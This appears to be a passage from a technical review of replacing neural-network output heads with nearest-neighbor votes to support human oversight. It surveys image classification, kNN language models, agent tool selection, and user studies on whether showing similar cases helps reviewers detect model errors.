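The term $1/\sqrt{k}$ reflects chance, since a few neighbors can have unrepresentative labels. The middle term covers the risk that the neighbors are too far from the query to predict its label well, and it shrinks as the memory grows. $L$ and $\mathcal{E}$ describe a smooth function that estimates the label from the representation, such as a linear head followed by a conversion to probabilities. $L$ limits how fast the function's output can change as the representation changes, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the function's average squared error compared with the true probabilities. If the encoder has discarded information about the label, $\mathcal{E}$ can't reach zero, however large the memory is.

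For a linear head, the length of the weight vector can be used as a proxy for $L$. Of two encoders with equally accurate linear heads, the one whose head has smaller weights should therefore work better with a neighbor vote. A head with large weights relies on small differences between representations, which a neighbor vote mostly ignores. This may explain the MAE encoder's poor result. Rimanic and colleagues tested 30 input transformations on six image and text datasets and found that both $\mathcal{E}$ and the weights affected how well the neighbor vote performed.

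The formula doesn't help decide how many cases to store, because with 1,024 numbers per representation, doubling the memory shrinks the middle term by less than a tenth of a percent. Real encoders do much better than the formula suggests. With one stored image per class, a vote using DINOv2 representations classifies 59% of ImageNet images correctly, and Geirhos and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they stored more images.

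### Unfamiliar images

Nguyen et al. and Geirhos et al. both stored ordinary ImageNet training photographs in memory and tested neighbor votes on images that differ from them. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means the study did not include that test.

| Test images | ResNet-50, softmax head | ResNet-50, neighbors | DINOv2, linear probe | DINOv2, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | – | – | 78.0 | 75.6 |
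| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) | – | – | 71.3 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, video games) | 36.2 | 36.2 | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 24.1 | 24.7 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| DAmageNet (subtly altered to fool classifiers) | 5.9 | 7.6 | – | – |
| Adversarial patch (a sticker-like pattern added) | 55.0 | 59.3 | – | – |

The ResNet-50 columns don't fully support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that neighbors consistently do better on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-R the advantage is 0.01 points, or about three images out of 30,000, and on DAmageNet both heads are nearly useless. The largest advantage is on the adversarial patch, an attack designed to make ResNet-50 label everything a toaster. The attack targeted the network with its usual head, so it was not designed to fool the neighbor vote. An attacker who knew about the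 vote could instead try to move the image's representation close to those of stored toaster pictures.

With DINOv2, by contrast, neighbors do slightly better than the linear probe on sketches but lose 12.5 points on ImageNet-A and 11.6 on ImageNet-R. Geirhos and colleagues point out that some ImageNet-A labels are questionable. For one photograph labeled "teddy bear", the system retrieved pictures of fences, which look like sensible matches. But the linear probe was scored against the same labels and still did far better, so bad labels can't be the main reason for the gap. A loss of under three points on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't mean the loss will stay small when the inputs change.

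When Geirhos and colleagues expanded the memory to around a billion images, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 73.7% on ImageNet-R and from 61.5% to 68.0% on sketches, but only from 58.8% to 61.1% on ImageNet-A. The linear probe was not trained on these extra images, which gave the larger memory an advantage. The labels also came from ViT-22B, a very large image classifier, rather than from people, so a reviewer who looked at the neighbors would see real pictures labeled with another opaque model's guesses.

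The choice of encoder can affect accuracy more than the choice of head. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests how well frozen encoders can find the right item among near-identical ones. An encoder trained with labels ranked the correct item first for 89.4% of all queries, but for only 62.5% when the query came from a photographer whose pictures were not in the stored collection. DINOv3 fell much less, from 94.4% to 85.2%. In the household-object experiment by Tao and colleagues, cluttered backgrounds lowered the accuracy of average-image prototypes by 43 points with DINOv2 but only 13 with MetaCLIP. A team can run this kind of test before the swap by photographing a few hundred objects under the conditions it expects in use.

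### New and finer classes

A neighbor vote has its clearest advantage over a linear head when new classes are added. A linear head has no weights for a class that was absent from its training, so it needs retraining, while a neighbor vote only requires storing labeled examples of the new class. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 classes from a dataset whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. The system correctly labeled 86% to 87% of the new classes' test images, depending on the voting rule, and its accuracy on the original thousand classes barely changed. The lack of overlap probably made this easier, because a new class that closely resembled an old one would compete with it for votes.

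They also simulated the discovery of a new species, using a collection of 10,000 plant and animal species. They stored 50 images of every species except one, then added images of the missing species a few at a time. Five to ten images were enough to improve accuracy on that species substantially. Even with none, the system placed it in the right genus 35% of the time, because the nearest stored images often showed close relatives.

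How much accuracy survives depends on whether the encoder has learned the relevant differences between classes. Nguyen and colleagues tested neighbor votes on photographs of 200 bird species with two ResNet-50 encoders. With the encoder trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, neighbor votes reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for a newly trained linear head on the same encoder. With the encoder trained on ImageNet, they reached only 54.7%, about 31 points lower than with the iNaturalist encoder. ImageNet has far fewer than 200 bird classes, so training on it did little to make the encoder separate similar species, the problem that Hui and colleagues describe.

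A ResNet-50 representation averages over the whole image, so a small marking on a wing has little influence on it. Comparing parts of images can recover some of this detail. Nguyen and colleagues retrieved the 50 nearest images, reordered them by how well their best-matching patches fit the query, and classified the query by a vote among the top 20. This raised accuracy on birds from 54.7% to 60.3% with the ImageNet encoder, but lowered it slightly, from 85.5% to 85.0%, with the better-suited encoder. The extra step therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the whole-image representation is weak.

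### Giving the final choice to another model

Geirhos and colleagues reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet by letting Gemini read the 50 neighbors and choose the label, which is higher than both the vote (83.5%) and the linear probe (86.3%).

This improves accuracy but gives up the easier oversight that the swap was meant to provide. An opaque model again makes the decision, and that model, Gemini, is much larger than the softmax head that the vote replaced. Gemini also receives the image itself, not just the representation, so the arrangement doesn't meet the definition of a head swap. To raise accuracy from 83.5% to 88.5%, Gemini must have overruled the vote on at least 5% of the images, and there is no record of why. Gemini could be prompted to explain its decisions, but the explanations might not reflect how it made them.

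Even the accuracy gain does not hold on every dataset. With ImageNet photographs in memory, Gemini was right on 68.4% of ImageNet-A and 72.3% of ImageNet-R, still below the linear probe's 71.3% and 74.4%. It might be better to use such a model as a second opinion, keeping the vote as the official decision and having a person review the cases where Gemini disagreed. The system's accuracy would then depend on how well that person judged the disputed cases, but every automatic decision would still have a vote that anyone could recount.

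### Storage and time

The linear head for a large DINOv2 encoder has 1,024 weights for each of 1,000 classes, which take about 4 megabytes at four bytes per weight. The memory for a neighbor vote holds 1,024 numbers for each of 1.28 million training images, or about 5.2 gigabytes, which is 1,280 times as much. The largest DINOv3 encoder produces 4,096 numbers per image, so its memory would take about 21 gigabytes. A single server can manage these sizes, but a billion images at 1,024 numbers each would need about 4 terabytes. Showing the neighbors to a reviewer also requires keeping the original images, which usually take far more space than their representations.

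For ImageNet, an exact search of the memory adds under 2% to the encoder's arithmetic. The search multiplies the query's 1,024 numbers with those of every stored case, which takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, while the encoder needs roughly 80 billion to process the image. A system that handles one query at a time may still have a noticeable delay, because it has to read all 5.2 gigabytes of the memory for each query. At a billion stored images, the search would need about twelve times as much arithmetic as the encoder, so an approximate search makes sense at that size.

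A team can also use a larger encoder to get by with a smaller memory. Geirhos and colleagues found that three sizes of DINOv2 reached about the same accuracy with different numbers of stored images. The smallest encoder, with 21 million parameters, needed all 1.28 million images. The middle one, with 86 million parameters, needed about 150,000, and the large one, with 300 million, needed about 70,000. The large encoder seems better for oversight, even though it takes longer to process each image, because 70,000 images is about 70 per class, and a small group of people could check every label before deployment.

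## Language models and agents: where a replaceable head exists

An image classifier makes one decision per input, so a reviewer who has checked the vote has checked everything the new head did. A language model makes a decision for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a 300-token answer takes 300 decisions. For each decision, the encoder turns the text so far into a representation, the head turns the representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks a token and adds it to the text. A new head changes only the step from representation to probabilities.

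The head is easy to replace. *FlashHead* (2026) describes a drop-in replacement for the heads of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 that needs no retraining. The replacement finds likely tokens faster by sorting the vocabulary into clusters in advance, but it gives a reviewer nothing new to look at. A head meant for oversight would have to choose each token on grounds that a person can read.

### A vote on the next token

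The best-known attempt is the nearest-neighbor language model, or kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced. Its memory has one entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry holds the representation of the text before that token, with the token itself as the label. To continue a new text, the system finds the stored contexts with the closest representations, and each one votes for the token that came next in its own text. Closer contexts get more weight, as in softmax voting. The system then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

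$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{neighbors}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}$$

A kNN-LM uses the same formula as Orhan's image memory. Researchers usually set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the old head keeps 70% to 90% of the weight and is blended with the memory rather than replaced.

If the system always picks the most probable token, the neighbors can't affect the outcome at many steps. They can overturn the model's first choice only when its lead over another token is smaller than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.25 when $\lambda = 0.2$. Suppose the model gives "Tesco" a probability of 0.6 and "Asda" 0.3, and every neighbor votes for "Asda". The blend gives "Asda" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 and "Tesco" 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the system writes "Tesco". A reviewer who looked at the neighbors would find unanimous support for a word the system didn't write. There are also far too many neighbors to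 read, because these systems typically consult 1,000 to 2,000 per token, or at least 300,000 for a 300-token answer.

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would make this a true swap, but it works badly. Language models are usually measured by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, report that the neighbors alone have infinite perplexity. Any token missing from the neighbors gets a probability of zero, and perplexity becomes infinite if even one such token comes next. This is a harsh test, since a vote among images also gives zero to most classes and is still usually right. But another sign of trouble is that, in examples from *Memory Decoder* (2025), a kNN-LM gives common function words such as "on" a lower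 probability than the model does by itself.

Xu and colleagues also found that much of the benefit doesn't depend on stored text. They replaced the memory with a second trained output layer, which has one list of weights per token and reads from a different point in the network. Mixing this layer's predictions with the model's gave about 55% of the improvement from the memory. In another test, they froze the network and retrained an ordinary head, which by itself lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.92. This strict head swap improved the model, but the new head is as opaque as the old one.

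*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) found that the memory helped GPT2-XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, less with rare tokens than with common ones. Khandelwal and colleagues had thought it was especially helpful for rare patterns such as factual knowledge, where a reviewer most wants a source. The memory lowered perplexity by 3.6 points on Wikipedia text, but by only 1.6 on a test set rebuilt to contain more rare tokens. For tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in a memory of 117 million, the neighbors gave the correct token less probability than the model did. In most cases a rare token was not among the 1,024 neighbors, so a reviewer trying to trace a word like "FreeBSD" to its source would often find no stored text that contains it.

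### Why looking things up doesn't combine facts

Language models with better perplexity usually perform better on other tasks too. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether this holds for kNN-LMs. They evaluated three models of seven to eight billion parameters on 22 datasets, with one memory built from Wikipedia, news and reviews and another from mathematics textbooks. The table shows some results for the first memory. Each cell gives the score without the memory, then with it. All rows except the first are percentages, where higher is better.

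| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 10.63 → 9.74 | 9.70 → 9.32 | 9.72 → 9.29 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.6 → 77.0 | 79.1 → 80.5 | 81.9 → 82.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two facts) | 22.7 → 22.5 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 21.0 → 20.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 41.8 → 38.3 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 46.4 → 46.2 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 14.8 → 12.1 | 45.7 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 36.5 |

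Geng and colleagues conclude that the memory hurts reasoning. That seems right for Llama-2, but most of the other changes are small. The best setting for Mistral gave the neighbors only a tenth of the weight, so they could do little harm. The safer conclusion is that the memory improved every model's text prediction but didn't clearly improve any model's reasoning.

Bad retrieval is only part of the problem. In a further test with Llama-3, Geng and colleagues built memories from the benchmarks' own questions and answers, so the correct answer was always among the neighbors. The score on HotpotQA rose from 25.1% to 49.9%, a large gain that still left half the questions wrong. The old head may account for some of these errors, since its prediction can outweigh a correct neighbor. They also searched for the value of $\lambda$ that best fit a few labeled examples from HotpotQA, using the ordinary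 memory. The best value was close to zero, which gives the neighbors almost no weight.

To answer one HotpotQA question, a model must name the actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The two facts are in different paragraphs of Wikipedia. The kNN-LM's neighbors were all passages about *Stargate*, each followed by the name of someone from that show, and it gave the wrong actor. A vote only adds up what came next in similar texts. It has no step that compares the casts of two shows and keeps the name on both lists. The encoder can sometimes do this, and the model without a memory answered correctly. But the vote can use the encoder's result only if the memory holds a similar context followed by the right name.

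The kNN-LM fails at arithmetic in the same way. When asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, it retrieved passages about route planning and passwords that ended in a number, and it answered 10 instead of 11. But the retrieved passages make such errors easy to diagnose. When a kNN-LM wrongly named Asda as the largest British supermarket chain, one of the retrieved passages ended with "Supermarket giant Asda", so anyone who saw it could guess the source of the error.

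Geng and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or memories might do better. Their largest memory had 610 million tokens, and storage makes it hard to go much further. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, put the size of a five-billion-token memory at 40 terabytes. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 8 petabytes. They instead train a network of a billion parameters to imitate the neighbors' votes. The network takes up 4 gigabytes, and the system produces its first token 5.6 times as fast as a kNN-LM. Mixed with Mistral-7B, it raised scores on five question-answering benchmarks by an average of 12.3% relative to the original scores. This suggests that the contents of a large memory can help answer questions. Replacing the memory with a network makes the idea practical, but the network is opaque, and a reviewer can no longer inspect the neighbors, which could have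 helped oversight. *Memory Decoder* compresses the memory in a similar way and has the same tradeoff.

### Classifying whole texts

Neighbor votes do much better when a language model's representation is used for a single decision with a few possible labels. In the simplest test, *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* replaced the softmax heads of two kinds of text network with a vote among 75 neighbors at each layer. Across five datasets of reviews, questions and opinions, accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 81.0%. The neighbors were labeled with the original model's predictions, which probably helped the vote agree with that model.

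The vote also shows more clearly which words mattered. The usual method removes one word at a time and measures how much the softmax probability falls. The paper instead measures the fall in the share of neighbors that agree with the decision. For movie-review sentences averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words per sentence, compared with 5.8 for the usual method. It was also less prone to errors on words that are negative only out of context, such as "terribly" in "talented and terribly charismatic". However, when a review makes the same point four times, removing any one word barely changes that share, and the method may highlight no words.

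In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020), Rajani, Krause and colleagues let the neighbors decide only when the old head is unsure. If the head's highest softmax probability is above a threshold, its label is used, and otherwise the neighbors vote. This raised the accuracy of the language encoder RoBERTa from 44.4% to 47.9% on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool classifiers. Accuracy on SNLI stayed at 82.8%. Like a blend, this method only partly replaces the old head, but it suits a reviewer better because each decision comes entirely from one head, and a log can record which. The drawback is that the opaque head still makes the decisions it is confident about, including the wrong ones.

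The neighbors also revealed a bad habit in BERT. The model had wrongly decided that a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt was contradicted by the sentence paired with it. The four nearest training cases all mentioned colors, and all had the label "contradiction". A separate method confirmed that the model was treating color words as evidence. (Rajani and colleagues also used neighbors to find mislabeled training cases.)

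*kNN-CM* (Bhardwaj, Li and colleagues, 2023) mixes the two heads' probabilities on 24 text tasks and reports improvements on most. On ANLI, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.7%. The best settings there used one to four neighbors and a $\lambda$ of about 0.99, which almost replaces the old head, leaving it about 1% of the weight. With four neighbors or fewer, a label that leads the vote leads by at least a quarter of the vote, so the old head can only break ties.

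There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. First, Bhardwaj and colleagues' classifier scored 46.5% when trained on 80% of the ANLI data but only 41.8% when trained on all of it. The classifier trained on all the data therefore seems to have been poorly trained, which would make it easy for the neighbors to improve on. Second, several other gains, including a jump from 56% to 64% on a small test of cause and effect, come from the same validation data that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to choose $\lambda$ and the number of neighbors. They also list interpretability as a limitation of their method, which is fair for a blend with hundreds of neighbors but less so for one with four.

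### Choosing tools inside an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are outside functions such as "search email" or "play song". Much of its output is free text, but in some steps it chooses from a fixed list, which is ordinary classification.

*TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of these steps in a working agent. The agent had used GPT-5.4 to shortlist useful tools from a large catalog, and each request took about 21,000 tokens, 7.5 seconds and 5 cents. The replacement is a set of decision trees that scores every tool using features such as the step number, the agent's latest written thought and which tools appeared together in earlier runs. It learned from 605 successful runs and takes 2.7 milliseconds per decision, while GPT-5.4 still does everything else.

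In a live test on 24 tasks involving phone, notes and music apps, the agent succeeded 27.1% of the time with the new selector and 29.2% with the old one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 18.8 percentage points worse to 16.7 points better with the new selector, so the test can't rule out a serious loss. Offline results are more reassuring, since on five apps the new selector's top nine choices included 92% to 100% of the tools that successful runs had used.

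The trees read features extracted from the agent's logs rather than a frozen encoder's representation, so this is not strictly a head swap. In a related task, choosing among 195 skills, TabAgent found 80% of the needed skills. When Levy and colleagues removed the log features and used only the text of the task and the candidates, or general-purpose embeddings of that text, every classifier they tried found only 10% to 21%. An agent's next step depends on what it has already done, and an embedding of the task description doesn't contain that information.

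Levy and colleagues wanted to cut costs, but their design also affects oversight. The selector can't invent a tool, and an auditor can rerun any decision from the logged features. Its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones fairly well (0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the system can send doubtful cases back to GPT-5.4. Nobody could follow the selector's 300 trees by hand, with up to 64 endpoints each, but other classifiers, including linear ones, did comparably well on the same features. A team that cares about oversight could therefore probably use a short linear head and lose little performance.

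The new selector also inherits the biases of the old one, GPT-5.4, because it learned from runs in which GPT-5.4 picked the tools. If GPT-5.4 consistently failed to pick a safer tool, the new selector would learn to do the same.

### Passing uncertain choices to a stronger model

Han, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *NIOCIS*, study the harder choice of what an agent should do next. They used September 2026 logs from a group of agents that handle computer security alerts, with 1,615 task records and 154 possible actions. At each step, a small model receives a list of the actions that followed the current one in past logs, about 40 on average, and gives each a probability without writing any text. Han and colleagues call this a typed decision and count it as correct if it matches the action the agents took, which was not necessarily the best one.

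One of their comparisons replaces only the head. The encoder, Laya, came with a head for choosing among options, which matched 8.6% of 3,875 test decisions without any training on these logs. A new linear head on the frozen encoder, trained on 12,613 logged decisions, matched 30.7%. Always picking the most common next action matched 26.8%, so the encoder added only about four points. Han and colleagues attribute this to the logs, which omitted the tools' results. Without those results, a reviewer would also struggle to judge whether an action made sense.

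Small errors add up over a task. The average task record has about eleven decisions, and even a head that matched 90% of decisions would match all eleven only 31% of the time. The linear head matched every decision in 2 of 345 records.

The fixed list of options helps oversight by limiting what the agent can do. But 7.9% of the actions the agents took were not on the list, so they would have been impossible. Some may have been mistakes worth blocking, and others were presumably the right response to something new. The model's confidence was informative when it was highest, as the most confident 15% of decisions were 91.9% accurate. Some of these were probably trivial, because about 7% of test decisions had hardly more than one option.

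Han and colleagues then let the linear head pass its less confident decisions to a large language model, MIMO Pro V2.6. The table shows how often the combined system matched the logs.

| Decisions passed to the large model | Match with the logs |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7% |
| 74.1% | 20.9% |
| 80.2% | 19.1% |
| 85.0% | 16.5% |
| All | 9.6% |

The large model made the results worse because it was worse at this task. It had no training on these logs and saw no tool results, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage. A smaller language model that Han and colleagues trained on the logs matched 31.9%. Passing decisions to another model can also work well. Han and colleagues cite a system by Wu and Lim that made 72.7% fewer calls to its strong model and succeeded on 95% of tasks, compared with 88% for the strong model alone. The result depends on whether the recipient is better at the cases it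 receives, and the small model's low confidence doesn't guarantee that.

A human reviewer who could see the tool results might well do better. But even at the most permissive threshold, the system would send the reviewer about eight of the eleven decisions in an average task, which is close to running the agent by hand.

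## Whether seeing the cases helps people judge the decision

A reviewer is useful only if they catch some of the system's mistakes. Showing them the cases behind a decision is supposed to help, but a decision head can be "inspectable" in three senses:

- Its rule is readable if a person can follow how the evidence leads to a label.
- Its output is predictable if a person who sees the evidence can say which label the head will choose.
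- Its errors are detectable if a person can tell its right labels from its wrong ones.

A neighbor vote is easy to read and predict, since anyone who sees the ten labels can count them. But if the encoder confuses two species of tern, all ten neighbors may belong to the wrong species, and a reviewer could understand the vote and still approve the mistake. Oversight requires that people can detect errors, though a predictable head is useful to a developer, who may want to know in advance what the system will do. The guessing test with annotators showed that a short sparse head is fairly predictable, but not that people notice its errors.

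Two experiments with prototype networks suggest that people can predict a network's decision with little help from the pictures. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, gave online workers the ten prototypes that ProtoPNet had matched most strongly to an image, each with a class number and a confidence level. The workers correctly predicted the network's label 96.0% of the time, though the test left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the decision. In a separate experiment, people judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches to show similar things. The workers could apparently work out the label from the class numbers and confidence levels, whether or not they thought the pictures looked alike.

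Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, ran a similar test without the class probabilities. About 50 people looked at the matches for ProtoPNet's two most likely classes and guessed which one it had predicted. They were right 51.5% of the time, when chance is 50%. A second group did the same for a modified network, in which each prototype covers a small region of the representation space and people see several training patches from that region instead of one. This group was right 62.1% of the time.

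Seeing several patches can correct a wrong impression. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the red throat mattered. The modified network's patches suggested that a broader set of features mattered, including the gray head and white breast. The gain is real but modest, and it comes from only ten test images. It also concerns what the network predicted, not whether the prediction was right.

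### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people can detect a neighbor vote's errors. They recruited non-experts online and showed each person 30 photographs, each with a model's label and confidence. Participants had to accept or reject each label. Some judged everyday objects from ImageNet, and others judged bird species. After the researchers removed a few near-random submissions, 709 participants remained, or about 60 for each method on each set of images. Half of the labels were wrong, so accepting every label would score 50%.

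One group judged the labels of an ordinary ResNet-50 with its softmax head and saw no explanation. Another judged labels chosen by a vote among 20 neighbors and saw up to five of the neighbors with the winning label. Two more groups judged the labels of EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which find matching parts in different ways and use them to reorder the neighbors before the vote. These groups also saw up to five images, with boxes marking the matching parts.

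The table gives the results in percent. Nguyen and colleagues report most of these figures, and the other two follow from them because half of the labels were wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy, objects | Accuracy, birds | Right bird labels accepted | Wrong bird labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6 | 65.5 | 89.9 | 41.2 |
| Nearest cases | 75.8 | 64.8 | 96.3 | 33.2 |
| Marked parts (EMD-Corr) | 78.9 | 67.6 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
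| Marked parts (CHM-Corr) | 77.2 | 69.7 | 86.0 | 53.5 |

People who saw the nearest cases accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels for birds. Their overall accuracy was close to that of people who saw no explanation only because they also accepted nearly all of the right labels. On familiar objects, they did clearly worse than people who saw no explanation. The acceptance rates imply that they rejected about 56% of the wrong labels for these objects, compared with 71% for the other group.

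### Why the nearest cases mislead

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the neighbors persuade people because the search picks them for their resemblance to the query, which they have whether the label is right or wrong. Bayes' rule makes this more precise. If $E$ is the evidence a reviewer sees, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{right})}{P(E\mid \text{wrong})}$$

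The closer the last fraction is to 1, the less the evidence should change the reviewer's mind. Suppose 90% of a system's labels are right, and five convincing pictures accompany 95% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing five convincing pictures should then raise the reviewer's confidence in a label from 90% to 91.4%. A reviewer who treats the pictures as strong confirmation will trust the system too much.

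The display made the problem worse by showing only neighbors from the predicted species. If 8 of the 20 neighbors were labeled as one species and 7 as another, people saw five pictures of the first species. The only sign that the count was close was the confidence figure, which would have been 40%. An engineer could easily fix this by also showing neighbors from the other species.

In the comparison with no explanation, each group saw different images, because the researchers drew them from each model's own right and wrong answers. A neighbor vote's mistakes may be harder to spot than a softmax head's, so the lower score on objects can't be attributed to the example pictures alone. This matters less to someone considering a head swap, since the swap changes both the mistakes and the evidence that reviewers see. The lower score also contrasts with an earlier experiment that Nguyen and colleagues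 cite, in which people did better with nearest examples than with no explanation.

Second, everyone, including people given no explanation, saw sample pictures of the predicted class before each question, three for objects and six for birds. These samples may be better evidence than the neighbors, because nobody chose them for their resemblance to the query. If the query looks unlike typical members of the class, people have reason to doubt the label, but the nearest members could hide that difference.

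The effect of the boxes is clearer, because other groups judged the same two methods with the boxes hidden. On birds, people's accuracy was 65.7% without boxes and 69.7% with them for CHM-Corr, and 64.1% and 67.6% for EMD-Corr. Without the boxes, people did about as well as with ordinary neighbors, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the boxes. Nguyen and colleagues propose two reasons for the improvement: the reordered images were more varied, and a box around a patch of background gives people a reason to distrust the match. The second fits this result better. On familiar objects, the boxes made no significant difference.

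### Showing the rival labels

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried another remedy in *PCNN* ("probable-class nearest neighbors"). They showed the nearest image from each of the five most likely classes instead of five images from the predicted class. A person deciding whether a bird is a Caspian tern would see one Caspian tern and four similar birds, so they could notice if another species was a better match.

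The 60 participants all judged the same bird classifier, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between the neighbor vote and the softmax head. People rejected 22.3% of the wrong labels when they saw five images from the predicted class, and 49.3% when they saw one image from each of five classes. Their overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%, even though they accepted fewer of the right labels (79.8% instead of 91.0%).

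The classifier in this test multiplied the old head's probabilities by the scores of a second trained network, so it was not a head swap. The display would work just as well with a neighbor vote. To produce it, the system would find the nearest stored case for each leading label, which needs no change to the head.

Errors were more common in these tests than they are in practice, since half of the labels were wrong. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 bird labels, 100 of them wrong, if people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the two studies.

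| What people saw | Wrong labels caught (of 100) | Right labels rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41 | 91 |
| Nearest cases | 33 | 33 |
| Marked parts (CHM-Corr) | 53 | 126 |
| Predicted class only (PCNN study) | 22 | 81 |
| Five likely classes (PCNN study) | 49 | 182 |

Someone who accepted everything would be right 900 times, and none of these groups would do better. This is discouraging, though the participants were not bird experts and might reject fewer labels if they knew that errors were rare. The comparison also treats missed errors and needless rejections as equally bad. Moving from one class to five catches 27 more errors and adds 101 needless rejections, so it is worth doing if a missed error is about four times as bad as a needless rejection. That seems plausible when a rejection only sends the case for a second look, but not when it delays urgent treatment.

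### Prototypes and the dispute over HIVE

People shown prototypes also believe many of a model's wrong predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one kind of task, people saw a bird photograph and the model's explanation, without species names, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, which compares the image with a prototype at each step down a decision tree, they believed 66.0% of the right predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones.

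Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they are given an explanation for it. However, the study can't show that the explanations increased trust, because it had no comparison group without explanations. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study does show that ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat in telling right predictions from wrong ones, while ProtoTree's barely helped.

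People did better when they could compare alternatives. In a second task, they saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the label they thought was correct. For images the model classified correctly, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. This fits the PCNN result, although Kim and colleagues did not run the task on images that these two models got wrong.

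Davoodi and colleagues object to several parts of HIVE's design:

- It covers only two prototype networks and one dataset.
- People rated vague qualities on a fine scale, which tends to give unreliable answers.
- The display hid the strength of each match and separated the prototypes by class, so people did not see the evidence as the model used it.
- Rectangles marked the matching regions and often covered more of the image than the model had responded to.

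HIVE's figures may underestimate what people could do with a better display of ProtoPNet. A person who sees ten matches but not their strengths can't tell when one of them decided the outcome, and a loose rectangle around the matched area can make a match on background leaves look like a match on a wing.

But Davoodi and colleagues' own experiments tested whether individual prototypes made sense, whether the matches looked similar and whether people could predict the label, so they don't show that people can detect errors. Their similarity results confirm one of the main findings of HIVE, in which Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores (a correlation of 0.06). Even the best of the six prototype networks in Davoodi and colleagues' study produced matches that people accepted only 43.0% of the time.

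The figure is low because a prototype network classifies an image correctly whenever the image is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if the two aren't close in absolute terms. Davoodi and colleagues trained one network to separate seven groups of cats and dogs with just seven prototypes. It was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions they matched.

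*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) also reports a user study in which people did not consider many learned prototypes useful. Its examples show why. Of the ten ProtoPNet prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, five showed its neck. A prototype showing a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles in other pictures. When the researchers cropped a photograph to the grebe's head, two of the three closest prototypes came from other species.

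All of these prototypes came from training. Situations that people choose themselves, as in the driving version of PW-Net, should at least be recognizable, which may partly explain why drivers' examples helped people in Kenny and colleagues' study. A recognizable example could still be a bad match for the current situation.

### Clinicians with similar cases

Similar cases might help doctors more than they help non-experts classifying bird photographs, because doctors know their subject and already learn from past cases. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested this with 302 clinicians from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each clinician diagnosed batches of 28 skin lesions, four for each of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one kind of support from a neural network.

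Clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probabilities for the seven diagnoses. It did not improve when they saw similar cases retrieved by the same network. The cases also took longer to use, averaging 16.5 seconds per lesion compared with 4.6 for the probabilities. Clinicians enlarged fewer of the retrieved pictures as the study went on, which suggests that they stopped finding them worth the effort.

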